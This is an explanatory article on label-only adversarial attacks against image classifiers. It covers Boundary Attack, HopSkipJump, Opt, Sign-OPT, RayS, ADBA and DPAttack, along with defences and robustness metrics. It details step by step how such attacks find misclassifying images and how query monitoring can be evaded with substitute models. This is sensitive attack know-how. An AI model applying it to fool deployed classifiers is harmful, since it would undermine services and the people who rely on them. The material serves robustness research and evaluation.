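# Label-only attacks on adversarially trained and otherwise defended image classifiers

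## What does a label-only attacker see, and what do the defences promise?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. An attacker can often alter a picture so slightly that a person sees the same thing as before, but the classifier names a different class. Such a picture is an adversarial example. A label-only attack finds one using only the class that the classifier names for each picture the attacker submits. Several kinds of defence exist, and some do little against an attacker who never looks inside the classifier.

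In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) attacked a model that recognised more than 500 brands, offered by Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition over the internet. They took photographs with a clearly visible brand name, cropped them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that the model got the brand right. Then they searched for a nearly identical picture for which it would name another brand, or none. Clarifai also returned confidence scores, but the researchers gave their attack only the brand name, such as "Pepsi" or "Verizon". For some logos, including Shell's and SAP's, the change needed was as small as on ordinary research models. Most images needed a larger change, and a few of the results showed faint noise. The researchers selected the photographs themselves and printed five per model, so their results show that the attack is possible but give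 little evidence of how often it works.

Some services return only labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Google Photos, which tagged users' pictures without scores.

### The attacker's problem

Write $F$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image with true label $y$, and $\epsilon$ for the perturbation limit, the largest change allowed. The attacker wants an image $x'$ such that

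$$F(x') \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon .$$

This attack is untargeted, so any wrong class will do. In a targeted attack, which is harder, the attacker picks a class $t$ beforehand and needs $F(x') = t$. Many of the 1,000 classes in the ImageNet photograph collection are closely related, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) remark in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that changing a label from German shepherd to Doberman may not mean much. They therefore ran targeted attacks on ImageNet. For a defender, resistance to untargeted attacks is the stronger claim, because those attacks are easier.

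The attacker can either look for any change within $\epsilon$ that produces a wrong answer, or find the smallest change that produces one and then compare its size with $\epsilon$. Label-only attacks mostly do the latter. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of 59 attacks, describes them as starting from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and working back towards the original.

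The reason lies in how little a label tells. Internally, the classifier computes a confidence $p_c(x)$ for each class $c$ and names the class with the highest. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, summarise the attacker's progress in one number, which for an untargeted attack on a correctly classified image is

$$S(x') = \max_{c \neq y} p_c(x') - p_y(x').$$

$S$ is positive exactly when the attack has succeeded, and the decision boundary is the set of images where $S$ equals zero. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute the gradient of $S$, which shows how to change every pixel to raise $S$ fastest. A score-based attacker sees the confidences, so they can calculate $S$ for each image they submit and estimate the gradient by comparing neighbouring images. A label-only attacker learns only whether $S$ is positive. If a change lowers the confidence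 in "cat" from 0.95 to 0.60, a score-based attacker can tell that it helped, but a label-only attacker sees "cat" both times. Labels carry much information only right beside the boundary, where a minute change flips them.

Ilyas and colleagues measured how many more queries an attack needs when the classifier returns less information, a query being one image submitted for an answer. They ran targeted attacks on one ImageNet network, changing each pixel value by at most 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the confidences for all classes, the median attack took 11,550 queries and 99.2% of attacks succeeded. With only the top class and its score, the median was 49,624 queries and the success rate was 93.6%. With the top class alone, the median was 2.7 million queries and the success rate was 90%, though this result rests on 100 images and the others on 1,000. Clarifai charged $2.40 per thousand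 queries for one of its models at the time, so a single label-only success would have cost about $6,500 at that price. Later label-only attacks need far fewer queries.

An attacker who sees only labels may still know a good deal about the defence. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows how the defence works, because its design will not stay secret. The defender may keep secret anything that is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each query. So a label-only attacker may well know that a service compresses every image on arrival, and may redesign the attack to account for the compression. Researchers call this an adaptive attack.

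### How large a change counts as small

Two measures of distance dominate the literature. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th pixel value, then

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| .$$

The ℓ2 norm is the overall length of the change and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. Changing one value by 3 and another by 4 gives an ℓ2 norm of 5 and an ℓ∞ norm of 4.

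The most common limit is 8/255 (about 0.031) in the ℓ∞ norm. Image files store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and papers usually rescale these to 0 to 1. The attacker can therefore raise or lower each value by at most 8 on the original scale, so a value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. Some papers write the same limit as 8, others as 0.031.

The two norms permit different changes. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, has ten classes of colour images, each with 32 by 32 pixels and 3,072 values. Changing every value in an image by eight levels gives an ℓ2 norm of $0.0314 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74$. Changing a single value from 0 to 1 gives an ℓ2 norm of only 1, but an ℓ∞ norm about 32 times the limit. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the limit.

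The limit also has to be small enough for the picture to keep its true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, mention an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.7. That figure cannot hold against all attacks, because an attacker who can change each pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. Even sensible limits are a simplification, since real attackers can rotate a picture or put a sticker on the object. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-based setting "highly limited", but defend it on the grounds that it is precise and that a classifier which fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

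### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L$ small on average, where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is for an image with a known label. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which looks for the allowed change to the image that raises the model's loss the most. Training chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change, which is the outer minimum.

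Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD begins at a random point within the limit. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss, and clips back any value that has left the permitted range. Then it repeats:

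$$x^{k+1} = \Pi \big( x^k + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y)) \big),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the clipping. On CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of two levels each within a limit of eight. The training procedure then updates the weights on the image that PGD arrived at, with its original label, as though it were an ordinary training image.

If the loss really is small for every change within the limit, as promised, there is nothing for any attacker to find, whether the attacker holds the weights or only reads labels. Training delivers less than this, because PGD finds a bad point that need not be the worst one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. So if much worse points exist, following gradients from random starts does not readily find them. Mądry and colleagues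 concede that isolated ones might exist.

Adversarial training reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unmodified images from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 45.8% when a white-box attacker ran 20 steps of PGD against it. Adversarial training also requires more capacity. If each training image is a point, the changes within the limit form a square around it. A straight line may separate the points of two classes and still cut through some squares. The boundary has to bend to pass between the squares, and that takes a larger network. When trained against PGD, the smallest networks in these experiments predicted the same class for every image.

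### Defences that work on the input, the answer or the search

Preprocessing defences apply a transformation $g$ to the input before classifying it, so the service returns $F(g(x))$. Typical transformations are JPEG compression, colour-depth reduction and denoising, which barely change how the image looks. They are meant to remove the fine detail that makes up a small perturbation. Many also have no usable derivative, which makes white-box attacks harder.

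Randomised defences make the classifier's answer depend on a fresh random draw. One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined randomly resizes and pads each image, and another switches off randomly chosen neurons. These defences are meant to make results unrepeatable, so that a gradient computed for one draw misleads the attacker on the next, and a label-only attacker close to the decision boundary may get different labels for the same image.

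Gradient masking, which a defence can cause by design or by accident, makes the model's gradients useless to an attacker who follows them. This happens when an operation has no proper derivative, when randomness scrambles the gradients, or when a very deep computation makes them vanish or explode. Masking can also hurt a score-based attacker. Brendel and colleagues point out that some training methods leave the model's confidence flat around each image, so comparing neighbouring scores yields nothing. Masking has little effect on a label-only attacker, who uses neither gradients nor scores.

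Query monitoring looks for the long runs of nearly identical images that label-only attacks submit and ordinary customers seldom do. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) propose a scheme in which the service stores a compact encoding of each account's recent images, measures how close each new image is to its nearest predecessors, and cancels the account when they are too close. The scheme is meant to deny the attacker enough queries to finish. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it misses an attacker who trains a substitute model offline, crafts the image on that model and submits only the result. The threshold must also balance detection against false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks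 such systems can detect for a given rate of false alarms.

### Moving the boundary or hiding it

These defences try to achieve two different things. For an image $x$ that the classifier gets right, let

$$r(x) = \min \{ \|x' - x\| : F(x') \neq y \}$$

be the distance to the nearest image that it gets wrong. A defence can move the decision boundary away, so that $r(x)$ rises above $\epsilon$. Then no adversarial example exists within the limit, and no amount of knowledge or patience will produce one. Or a defence can leave $r(x)$ where it was and make the nearby mistake harder to find.

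Adversarial training aims to move the decision boundary. Gradient masking leaves the boundary in place but makes it harder to find using gradients, and query monitoring interrupts the attacker's search for it. Preprocessing could move the boundary or only mask gradients. For example, compression changes which images the whole system misclassifies if it removes small perturbations, but not if it only makes the derivative unusable. Randomisation is hard to categorise because a randomised classifier has no sharp boundary, only a zone in which its answer varies.

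*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), an early paper on gradient masking, makes the basic argument that hiding a model's gradients does not remove the directions in which it is sensitive, and that an attacker can find them by other means. The researchers attacked a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon, without access to its gradients and ignoring the scores it returned. They used 800 label queries to train a substitute model, then crafted images on the substitute. Amazon's model misclassified 96.19% of them. This shows that hiding gradients gives little protection on its own, but it doesn't measure how a hardened service would fare, because the model was undefended and the attack had a generous limit of 0.3 per pixel value.

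Athalye, Carlini and Wagner argue that merely making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. A year later, Carlini and Wagner proposed query monitoring with Chen, and judged it by how many accounts an attacker would use up. The two positions are compatible, because a search that is ten times longer hardly matters to an attacker who runs the model on his own computer but does matter to one who pays per query and loses an account at each detection. A label-only attacker is normally in the latter position, so hiding the boundary can have real value to a service, though that value falls whenever somebody invents a more efficient attack.

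The two effects are easy to confuse from the outside, since both make attacks fail. A white-box attacker can do everything a label-only attacker can, so if label-only attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, the gradients were misleading. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) treats this pattern as a strong indication of masking. Its absence is weaker evidence that there is no masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defence can pass the customary five-point check for masking and still owe its apparent robustness to it. Similarly, a label-only attack that succeeds within $\epsilon$ proves that the boundary lies within that distance of the image, but one that fails may only have stopped too soon.

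## How do label-only attacks find adversarial images?

Most label-only attacks start from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and move it towards the original. Label-only attacks differ mainly in how much information they get from each label. The Boundary Attack of 2017 used labels only to accept or reject random moves. Its successors need far fewer queries because they use labels to estimate the boundary's orientation, measure distances or compare directions.

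### A random walk along the boundary

Brendel and colleagues start an untargeted Boundary Attack from noise, drawing every pixel value at random between 0 and 255. They draw again if the classifier puts the result in the original image's class. A targeted attack starts from any image the classifier puts in the target class.

Each round has two steps. First, the attack draws random noise, scales it to a fraction $\delta$ of the current distance to the original, and projects the result onto the sphere around the original that passes through the current image. This changes the image while keeping its distance from the original the same. If the classifier still misclassifies the image, the attack moves it straight towards the original, shortening the distance by a small fraction $\epsilon$ (a step size, unrelated to the perturbation limit). If the classifier is wrong again, the attack keeps the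 new image. Otherwise it goes back to the previous one and draws new noise.

The attack adjusts both fractions as it runs. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of all short sideways moves should land on the side where the classifier errs. If far fewer than half do, the moves are too long for the boundary's curvature, and the attack shortens them. If half or more do, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward step in the same way, and the walk has converged when that step shrinks to zero.

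The method works with any yes-or-no test that the attacker can run, because it doesn't require knowing how the classifier reached its answer. However, it wastes queries, because a random direction among thousands of pixel values is seldom a good one, and a rejected move indicates only that the steps may be too long.

### Estimating which way the boundary faces

HopSkipJump, by Chen and colleagues, puts the failed moves to use. Suppose the current image $x_t$ lies on the boundary. The attack adds many tiny random vectors $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_B$ to it, all of the same length, and submits each result. Let $\phi$ be $+1$ if the classifier errs on an image and $-1$ if it doesn't. The attack then computes

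$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta_i)\, \delta_i .$$

The sum adds each probe that lands on the wrong-answer side and subtracts each one that lands on the other side. Subtracting a probe reverses it, so every term points into the wrong-answer region, at least where the boundary is flat. The components along the boundary point in different directions and tend to cancel, while the components perpendicular to it add up. So $u$ approximates the boundary's normal, the direction that leads most directly into the wrong-answer region. This is also the direction of the gradient of $S$, which a white-box attacker would compute directly.

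The approximation is rough. For a flat boundary and $d$ pixel values, the cosine of the angle between $u$ and the true normal is roughly $\sqrt{c/(1+c)}$, where $c = 2B/(\pi d)$. With $B = 100$ probes on a CIFAR-10 image ($d = 3{,}072$), the cosine is 0.14, which corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees. Reducing the angle to 60 degrees would take about 1,600 probes. Even the 100-probe estimate is about ten times better aligned with the normal than a typical random direction, and it points to the correct side of the boundary.

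Each round of the $\ell_2$ version has three stages:

1. **Binary search.** The attack halves the line between its current image and the original again and again, keeping the half in which the label changes, until it has an image just on the wrong-answer side. On CIFAR-10 the prescribed precision takes 18 queries.
2. **Estimating the normal.** It sends $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in round $t$ and computes $u$. Each probe has a length of roughly the current distance divided by $d$.
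3. **Step.** It moves along $u$ by the current distance to the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$. If the classifier no longer errs there, it halves the step until it does.

Ten rounds take about 2,400 queries on CIFAR-10, nearly all of them probes. The attack can send all the probes in a round at once, whereas the random walk needs the answer to each query before it can take its next step.

The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so more than half of the probes tend to be misclassified. Chen and colleagues therefore subtract the average of $\phi$ from each $\phi$ before summing. Otherwise, a batch in which almost every probe returned $+1$ would add up to little more than random noise.

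The step helps even though it takes the image further from the original, and a two-dimensional example is enough to show why. Suppose an image has just two pixel values, $a$ and $b$, which can be any real numbers. The original is $(0,0)$, the classifier errs wherever $a + b$ exceeds 2, and the attack starts at $(4,0)$. The boundary point nearest the original is $(1,1)$, at a distance of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.414$.

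Binary search towards the original finds $(2,0)$, at distance 2. The normal points diagonally, equally along $a$ and $b$. A step of $2/\sqrt{1} = 2$ in that direction leads to $(3.41, 1.41)$, which is further out, but the straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary in a better place, $(1.41, 0.59)$. With the exact normal in every round, the attack proceeds as follows:

| Round $t$ | Boundary point | Distance | Step | Point after the step |
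|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.00, 0.00) | 2.000 | 2.00 | (3.41, 1.41) |
| 2 | (1.41, 0.59) | 1.531 | 1.08 | (2.18, 1.35) |
| 3 | (1.23, 0.77) | 1.453 | 0.84 | (1.83, 1.36) |
| 4 | (1.15, 0.85) | 1.430 | 0.71 | (1.65, 1.36) |

Each step brings the line from the original closer to a right angle with the boundary. At $(1,1)$ it reaches a right angle, and another step along the normal would lead back to the same point. Real attacks progress more slowly because $u$ is only an estimate and real boundaries are curved.

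Chen and colleagues prove that a procedure of this kind converges, under conditions that the attack doesn't quite meet. The theorem assumes two classes, an exact gradient, and a function $S$ whose gradient changes gradually and never vanishes on the boundary. It covers steps of distance $\times\, t^{-q}$ for $q$ strictly between ½ and 1, but the attack uses $1/\sqrt{t}$, which makes $q$ exactly ½. Convergence means only that the line from the original image to the adversarial one ends up perpendicular to the boundary, which can happen at a point that isn't the nearest one. Chen and colleagues think targeted runs may get stuck at such points, because they start from an arbitrary picture of the target class.

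Keeping the probes very short limits the systematic error in the direction of $u$. A second theorem bounds this error by a quantity that grows with the square of the probe length and the square of $d$, so making the length proportional to $1/d$ keeps the bound from growing with the size of the image.

For the ℓ∞ norm, HopSkipJump uses only the sign of each entry of $u$, so it moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. It then returns to the boundary by clipping each value to a narrower and narrower band around its value in the original image.

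### Measuring distance along a direction

Another approach turns labels into a number that the attacker can minimise. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, define for each direction $v$ the distance at which a straight line from the original first reaches a wrong answer:

$$g(v) = \min \Big\{ \lambda > 0 : F\Big(x + \lambda \frac{v}{\|v\|}\Big) \neq y \Big\} .$$

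The smallest value of $g$ over all directions is $r(x)$, the distance to the nearest misclassified image. Although the label jumps from one class to another, $g$ usually varies smoothly with direction. In the two-dimensional example, $g$ is 2 along the $a$ axis, 1.73 after a 10-degree turn towards the diagonal, and 1.414, its minimum, at 45 degrees. An attacker can therefore measure the small improvement from a small turn, much as an attacker who sees confidence scores can measure the effect of a small change to an image.

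Their method, the Opt attack, measures $g$ by queries. For the first direction it tests points at regular intervals along the line until the label changes, then closes in by binary search. Later directions differ little from earlier ones, so it starts from the last known distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the label flips, and searches that short stretch. To find a better direction it perturbs $v$ slightly with a random vector $w$ and measures again:

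$$\hat{g} = \frac{g(v + \beta w) - g(v)}{\beta}\, w, \qquad \beta = 0.005 .$$

This estimates how $g$ changes around $v$. The attack averages this estimate over 20 random vectors, moves $v$ in the direction opposite to the average, and repeats. It chooses the length of each move by trial.

Cheng and colleagues proved a convergence rate for their attack, which they say no earlier label-only attack had. If the gradient of $g$ changes gradually and the binary searches are precise enough, the attack needs on the order of $d/\tau^2$ updates to bring the average squared gradient of $g$ down to $\tau^2$. This guarantee, too, concerns reaching a direction that small turns no longer improve, which may not be the best direction. The attack also works on decision trees, which have no gradients for a white-box attacker to compute. On one CIFAR-10 network, it needed about 77,000 queries per image to get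 roughly as close as the random walk did with 124,000.

Most of those queries went into binary searches. Sign-OPT, a 2020 successor from a partly overlapping team, avoids many of them by checking only whether $g$ rises or falls when the direction is perturbed. This takes one query, which tests the perturbed direction at the old distance $g(v)$. If the classifier errs there, the boundary is closer in the new direction; otherwise, it is probably farther away. Sign-OPT typically does this for 200 random vectors, according to *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It then adds the vectors up, each with a plus or minus sign depending on the result. The sum has the same form as HopSkipJump's $u$, but Sign-OPT perturbs the search direction from the original image, whereas HopSkipJump perturbs an image on the boundary.

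### Searching only the corners

Chen and Gu (2020) dropped gradient estimation in *RayS*. They point out that the earlier attacks focused on the ℓ2 norm and treated ℓ∞, the more common limit for defended models, as secondary. RayS considers only directions whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, so it changes every pixel value by the same amount and chooses only whether each goes up or down.

If the boundary is flat, this restriction does not exclude the best perturbation under the ℓ∞ norm. When an attacker may change each value by at most a fixed amount, the most effective change raises or lowers every value by the full amount, which puts it at a corner of the allowed region. Real boundaries are not flat, but Chen and Gu cite earlier experiments in which the perturbations PGD found also lay mostly at these corners.

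A CIFAR-10 image still has $2^{3072}$ such directions, so RayS searches greedily. It starts with all entries at $+1$, which brightens the whole picture. It then flips the signs of a block of entries and tests the new direction with one query, at the shortest distance to the boundary found so far. If the classifier still labels that image correctly, RayS drops the new direction. Otherwise, it runs a binary search for the boundary along the new direction and adopts that direction if the distance is shorter.

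Most reversals fail, but each failure uses only one query, whereas a binary search can use about 20. RayS first reverses the whole vector, then each half, each quarter and so on, down to single values if enough queries remain. Starting with large blocks makes sense because neighbouring pixels tend to influence the classifier in the same direction. The attack has no step size or probe length to tune.

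Chen and Gu prove that the simplest version, which reverses one sign at a time, ends at a direction that no single reversal can improve, though a better one may exist two or more reversals away. The proof also relies on the one-query check. They argue that a direction that fails this check can only be worse, which is true if each line from the original image crosses the decision boundary only once. If a line enters a thin misclassified region and leaves it before the tested distance, the check returns the correct label and RayS discards a better direction. This error causes the attack to miss adversarial images but not to report false ones.

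### Comparing pairs and starting closer

Two recent attacks keep RayS's $+1$ and $-1$ directions but save queries in other ways. One of them, ADBA, published in 2025, avoids most of the binary searches. As Liu and colleagues describe it, ADBA takes two neighbouring blocks, reverses each in turn, and tests the two resulting directions at the current distance. If only one makes the classifier err, ADBA adopts it. If neither does, it keeps the old direction. If both do, it reduces the distance step by step until one fails or it reaches a cap, such as eight steps, and then adopts a direction that still works. ADBA only needs to know which direction is better, and this takes fewer queries than measuring exactly how good each one is.

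Liu and colleagues' own attack, DPAttack (2026), starts from a better direction. It cuts the original image into small blocks, of 8 by 8 pixels for example, and applies the transform that JPEG compression uses, which describes each block as a mixture of patterns from flat to finely striped. It calculates how much each pattern's strength varies across the image's blocks. It then draws random noise with the same variation in each pattern, converts the noise back to pixels and keeps only the signs. The resulting direction has patches in which neighbouring values rise or fall together.

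The idea is that classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images. Liu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures by adding noise to one pattern at a time and recording the model's loss. In the brightness channel, the correlation between sensitivity and natural variation was 0.81 for a vision transformer and 0.70 for an adversarially trained network. For ResNet-50, a standard undefended network, it was only 0.03 in brightness but above 0.9 in both colour channels. The start still worked well on ResNet-50, reaching the boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.363 for a Gaussian-noise start and 0.354 for ADBA's. Something other than the match in brightness may therefore explain the start's success.

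DPAttack generates directions without queries but uses queries to choose one. It tries several block sizes at a common distance, drops those that fail while others succeed, and shortens the distance for the rest. This takes about 15 queries on ordinary models and 25 on adversarially trained ones. DPAttack also compares the selected direction with one made from randomly coloured squares, which did slightly better on adversarially trained models.

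DPAttack then searches much as ADBA does, but it forms its blocks differently. RayS and ADBA cut the vector into equal lengths regardless of where patches begin and end, so a block can split a patch or combine unrelated patches. Reversing such a block corrects some signs and spoils others, so the gains and losses offset each other. DPAttack treats each run of equal signs in its starting direction as a unit and reverses groups of whole runs. An ImageNet image has about 150,000 values, but the starting direction has only about 6,000 to 20,000 runs, depending on the block size. DPAttack also stores a direction that succeeded alone and compares it with later ones. On an undefended ResNet-50 with 50 queries per image, DPAttack succeeded on 55% of images, compared with 22.5% for ADBA.

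Liu and colleagues support the design with five theorems that compare the attack's direction with the signs of the loss gradient, which a one-step white-box attack would use.

The first theorem gives a number of random sign vectors that should be enough for at least one to reach a chosen cosine with the gradient. This number grows exponentially with $d$. For a cosine of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, with a 50% chance of success, it is about $1.5 \times 10^{13}$. Liu and colleagues take the theorem to show that RayS can work in principle, but RayS improves one vector step by step instead of drawing vectors at random. The theorem also cannot hold for every gradient, although it is stated that way. If a single pixel value out of 3,072 determined the loss, no vector of $+1$s and $-1$s could have a cosine above $1/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.018$ with the gradient.

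The second theorem, on RayS's search by blocks, assumes that the loss is locally smooth, that the boundary is locally flat, and that RayS picks a nearly optimal block at each stage. Under these conditions, the final direction agrees with the gradient's signs, but less closely as the selection errors accumulate. The result depends heavily on the last assumption, and whether RayS finds good blocks is a large part of what one would want to know.

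The third theorem states that DPAttack's starting direction has positive expected agreement with the gradient's signs. It assumes that the noise correlates positively, on average, with a random stand-in for the gradient, and that the stand-in is close enough to the true gradient. This is hard to reconcile with how the attack works. DPAttack draws its noise without querying the model, and any noise pattern is as likely as its exact negative, so its expected agreement with a given gradient is zero, as it is for ordinary random noise. Matching the noise to the image's patterns could make strong agreement and strong disagreement more common, but by equal amounts. The measured distances are better evidence for the starting direction than the theorem is.

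The last two theorems compare grouping by runs with cutting into equal lengths. Both assume that the gradient's signs form coherent patches and that the starting direction already agrees with them slightly. The fourth states that grouping by runs gives at least as much expected agreement as equal cuts after any number of queries. The fifth estimates how many queries it takes to recover all the signs. For a patch of size $|B|$, equal cuts need on the order of $\log_2(d/|B|)$ queries, while grouping by runs needs on the order of the number of runs that overlap the patch.

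Liu and colleagues measured these quantities on ImageNet networks and found about 16 or 17 for equal cuts and about 1 for runs. But among the largest gradient entries in convolutional networks, the patches had shrunk to about one value each. A patch of one value overlaps exactly one run whatever the starting direction, so the second figure is weak evidence of the quality of the runs. There is more direct evidence in the search itself, where DPAttack's direction stayed closer to the gradient's signs throughout than the direction of the same attack with equal cuts, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet images.

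### What the attacks take for granted

All of these attacks rely on conditions that an undefended classifier normally meets and a defence can take away.

Binary search is the step that depends most on the classifier always giving the same image the same answer. One wrong answer makes it discard the half of the line that contains the boundary, and no later query rechecks that half. If each of HopSkipJump's 18 answers had a 5% chance of being wrong, at least one would be wrong in about 60% of searches. RayS's one-query check has the same weakness, because one false "correct" makes it discard a good block. Wrong answers affect HopSkipJump's sum $u$ less, because occasional errors among a hundred probes partly cancel. PopSkipJump, a later variant, adapts the whole procedure to classifiers whose answers vary.

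**Several attacks assume that the boundary is smooth close up.** HopSkipJump estimates the boundary's normal, $u$, in a tiny neighbourhood, then takes a step thousands of times longer than its probes. If the boundary is jagged at the scale of the probes, $u$ is a poor guide to the direction of that step. GeoDA, another attack of this family, also relies on the boundary being nearly flat near the image. Opt needs $g$ to change gradually as the direction turns, and the Boundary Attack adjusts its steps on the assumption that half of them succeed. RayS and its successors don't estimate a normal, but they assume that neighbouring pixels have similar effects and that lines cross the boundary once.

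HopSkipJump relies on very small changes, or probes, reaching the model intact. At a distance of 2 from a CIFAR-10 original, each probe has a total length of about 0.00065, or roughly 0.00001 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. One level in an image file is about 0.004, more than 300 times as much. A service that rounds its inputs to whole levels could therefore erase most probes before they reached the model, unless the attacker made them larger. RayS is much less exposed to rounding because, at a distance of 8/255, reversing a sign moves a pixel value by 16 levels.

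**The attacker may send many similar images.** In its first round, HopSkipJump submits 100 images that no person could tell apart, and in each later round it submits a larger batch around a new point. Binary searches also end in near-duplicates, and RayS's images grow more alike as its blocks shrink. Chen and colleagues noted that a service might treat a burst of similar queries as fraud, and gave this as a reason to design attacks that need fewer queries.

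## How is robustness against these attacks measured?

Researchers report the outcome of a label-only attack in four main ways: the model's robust accuracy, the attack's success rate, the distance to the closest adversarial image found, and the success rate after a given number of queries. All four depend on the attack as well as the defence. A model can score well because its decision boundary is far from the images, or because the attack was poorly suited to it or stopped too early.

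### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. Images that the model got wrong before the attack count against it too. The success rate of an untargeted attack ignores those original mistakes. Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, a comparison of 15 attacks on 16 models, define it as the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. If $A$ is the accuracy on unmodified images, $R$ the robust accuracy and $s$ the success rate, then

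$$s = \frac{A - R}{A} \quad \text{and} \quad R = A\,(1 - s).$$

Suppose an attack lowers accuracy from 85% to 55%. Out of every 100 test images, the model gets 85 right before the attack, and the attack succeeds on 30 of those, so the success rate is 30/85, or 35.3%. When Chen and Gu ran RayS on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, its accuracy fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, a success rate of 38.2%.

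A model can have a low attack success rate and still be inaccurate. One that puts every CIFAR-10 image in the same class classifies only 10% of them correctly, but no attack can change its predictions, so the success rate is 0% and the robust accuracy is 10%. This is a good reason to follow Carlini and colleagues' advice to always report accuracy on unmodified images.

Papers also divide by different totals when they calculate success rates. Dong and colleagues divide targeted successes by the number of all test images, and untargeted successes by the number of initially correct images. Liu and colleagues divide by the 200 images they attacked, which matches Dong and colleagues' untargeted formula only if the model classified all 200 correctly beforehand. The difference can be large for defended ImageNet models. One adversarially trained network in Dong and colleagues' comparison had an accuracy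 of 64.3% on unmodified images, so dividing all errors by all images in an unfiltered sample would give a success rate of 35.7% before the attack sent any queries. Chen and Gu avoid this problem by using 1,000 initially correct images for success rates and 1,000 unfiltered images for robust accuracy.

### Distances and curves

Most label-only attacks keep shrinking the perturbation until they run out of queries, so an evaluator can give each image the same query budget and record the distance from the original to the closest adversarial image found. The usual summary is the median of these distances. It doesn't require choosing a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, and every image contributes to it, including those on which the attack would fail under such a limit.

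The full list of distances gives the robust accuracy at any limit $\epsilon$, as well as the median distance. Robust accuracy is the share of test images whose distance exceeds $\epsilon$, counting images the model already gets wrong as distance zero. Carlini and colleagues point out that an evaluator can therefore sort the distances and draw the whole curve of accuracy against perturbation limit from a single run. An attack that works within a fixed limit needs a new run for each limit, or a search for the smallest limit at which it succeeds on each image.

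A mean distance is harder to interpret, because a few images that need large changes can raise it. In Chen and Gu's test of the adversarially trained network, RayS found an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.038, above the limit of 0.031. Yet the model misclassified 46% of the test images when changes were kept within that limit, including images it got wrong without any changes.

Dong and colleagues draw a second curve, of accuracy against the number of iterations or queries. It distinguishes a defence that falls to zero accuracy after 100 iterations from one that does so after 10. They also found that the ranking of two defences against the same attack can reverse when the perturbation limit or the number of iterations changes, so a comparison at a single setting may not hold at others.

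The curves also help to find mistakes in the evaluation. Allowing a larger perturbation should never lower the success rate, and at very large limits the model should do no better than guessing. According to Carlini and colleagues, ℓ∞ noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable, so if accuracy is still high at that limit, the attack is probably not working. They also recommend checking that an attack reaches 100% success when the perturbation has no limit. Label-only attacks that start from a misclassified image pass this check automatically, so passing it is little evidence that they work.

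### Why a failed attack proves little

If a label-only attack finds a misclassified image within $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, then $r(x)$, the distance to the nearest such image, is at most $\epsilon$. A white-box attacker can run the same attack, so every image it finds also counts against the model in the white-box setting. For the same model, test images, norm and limit,

$$R_{\text{true}} \;\le\; R_{\text{white-box}} \;\le\; R_{\text{label-only}} .$$

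$R_{\text{true}}$ is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change. $R_{\text{white-box}}$ is the accuracy that remains after the best possible use of white-box access. A particular white-box attack such as PGD can fail on images where a label-only attack succeeds, so the accuracy measured with it may be higher than $R_{\text{label-only}}$.

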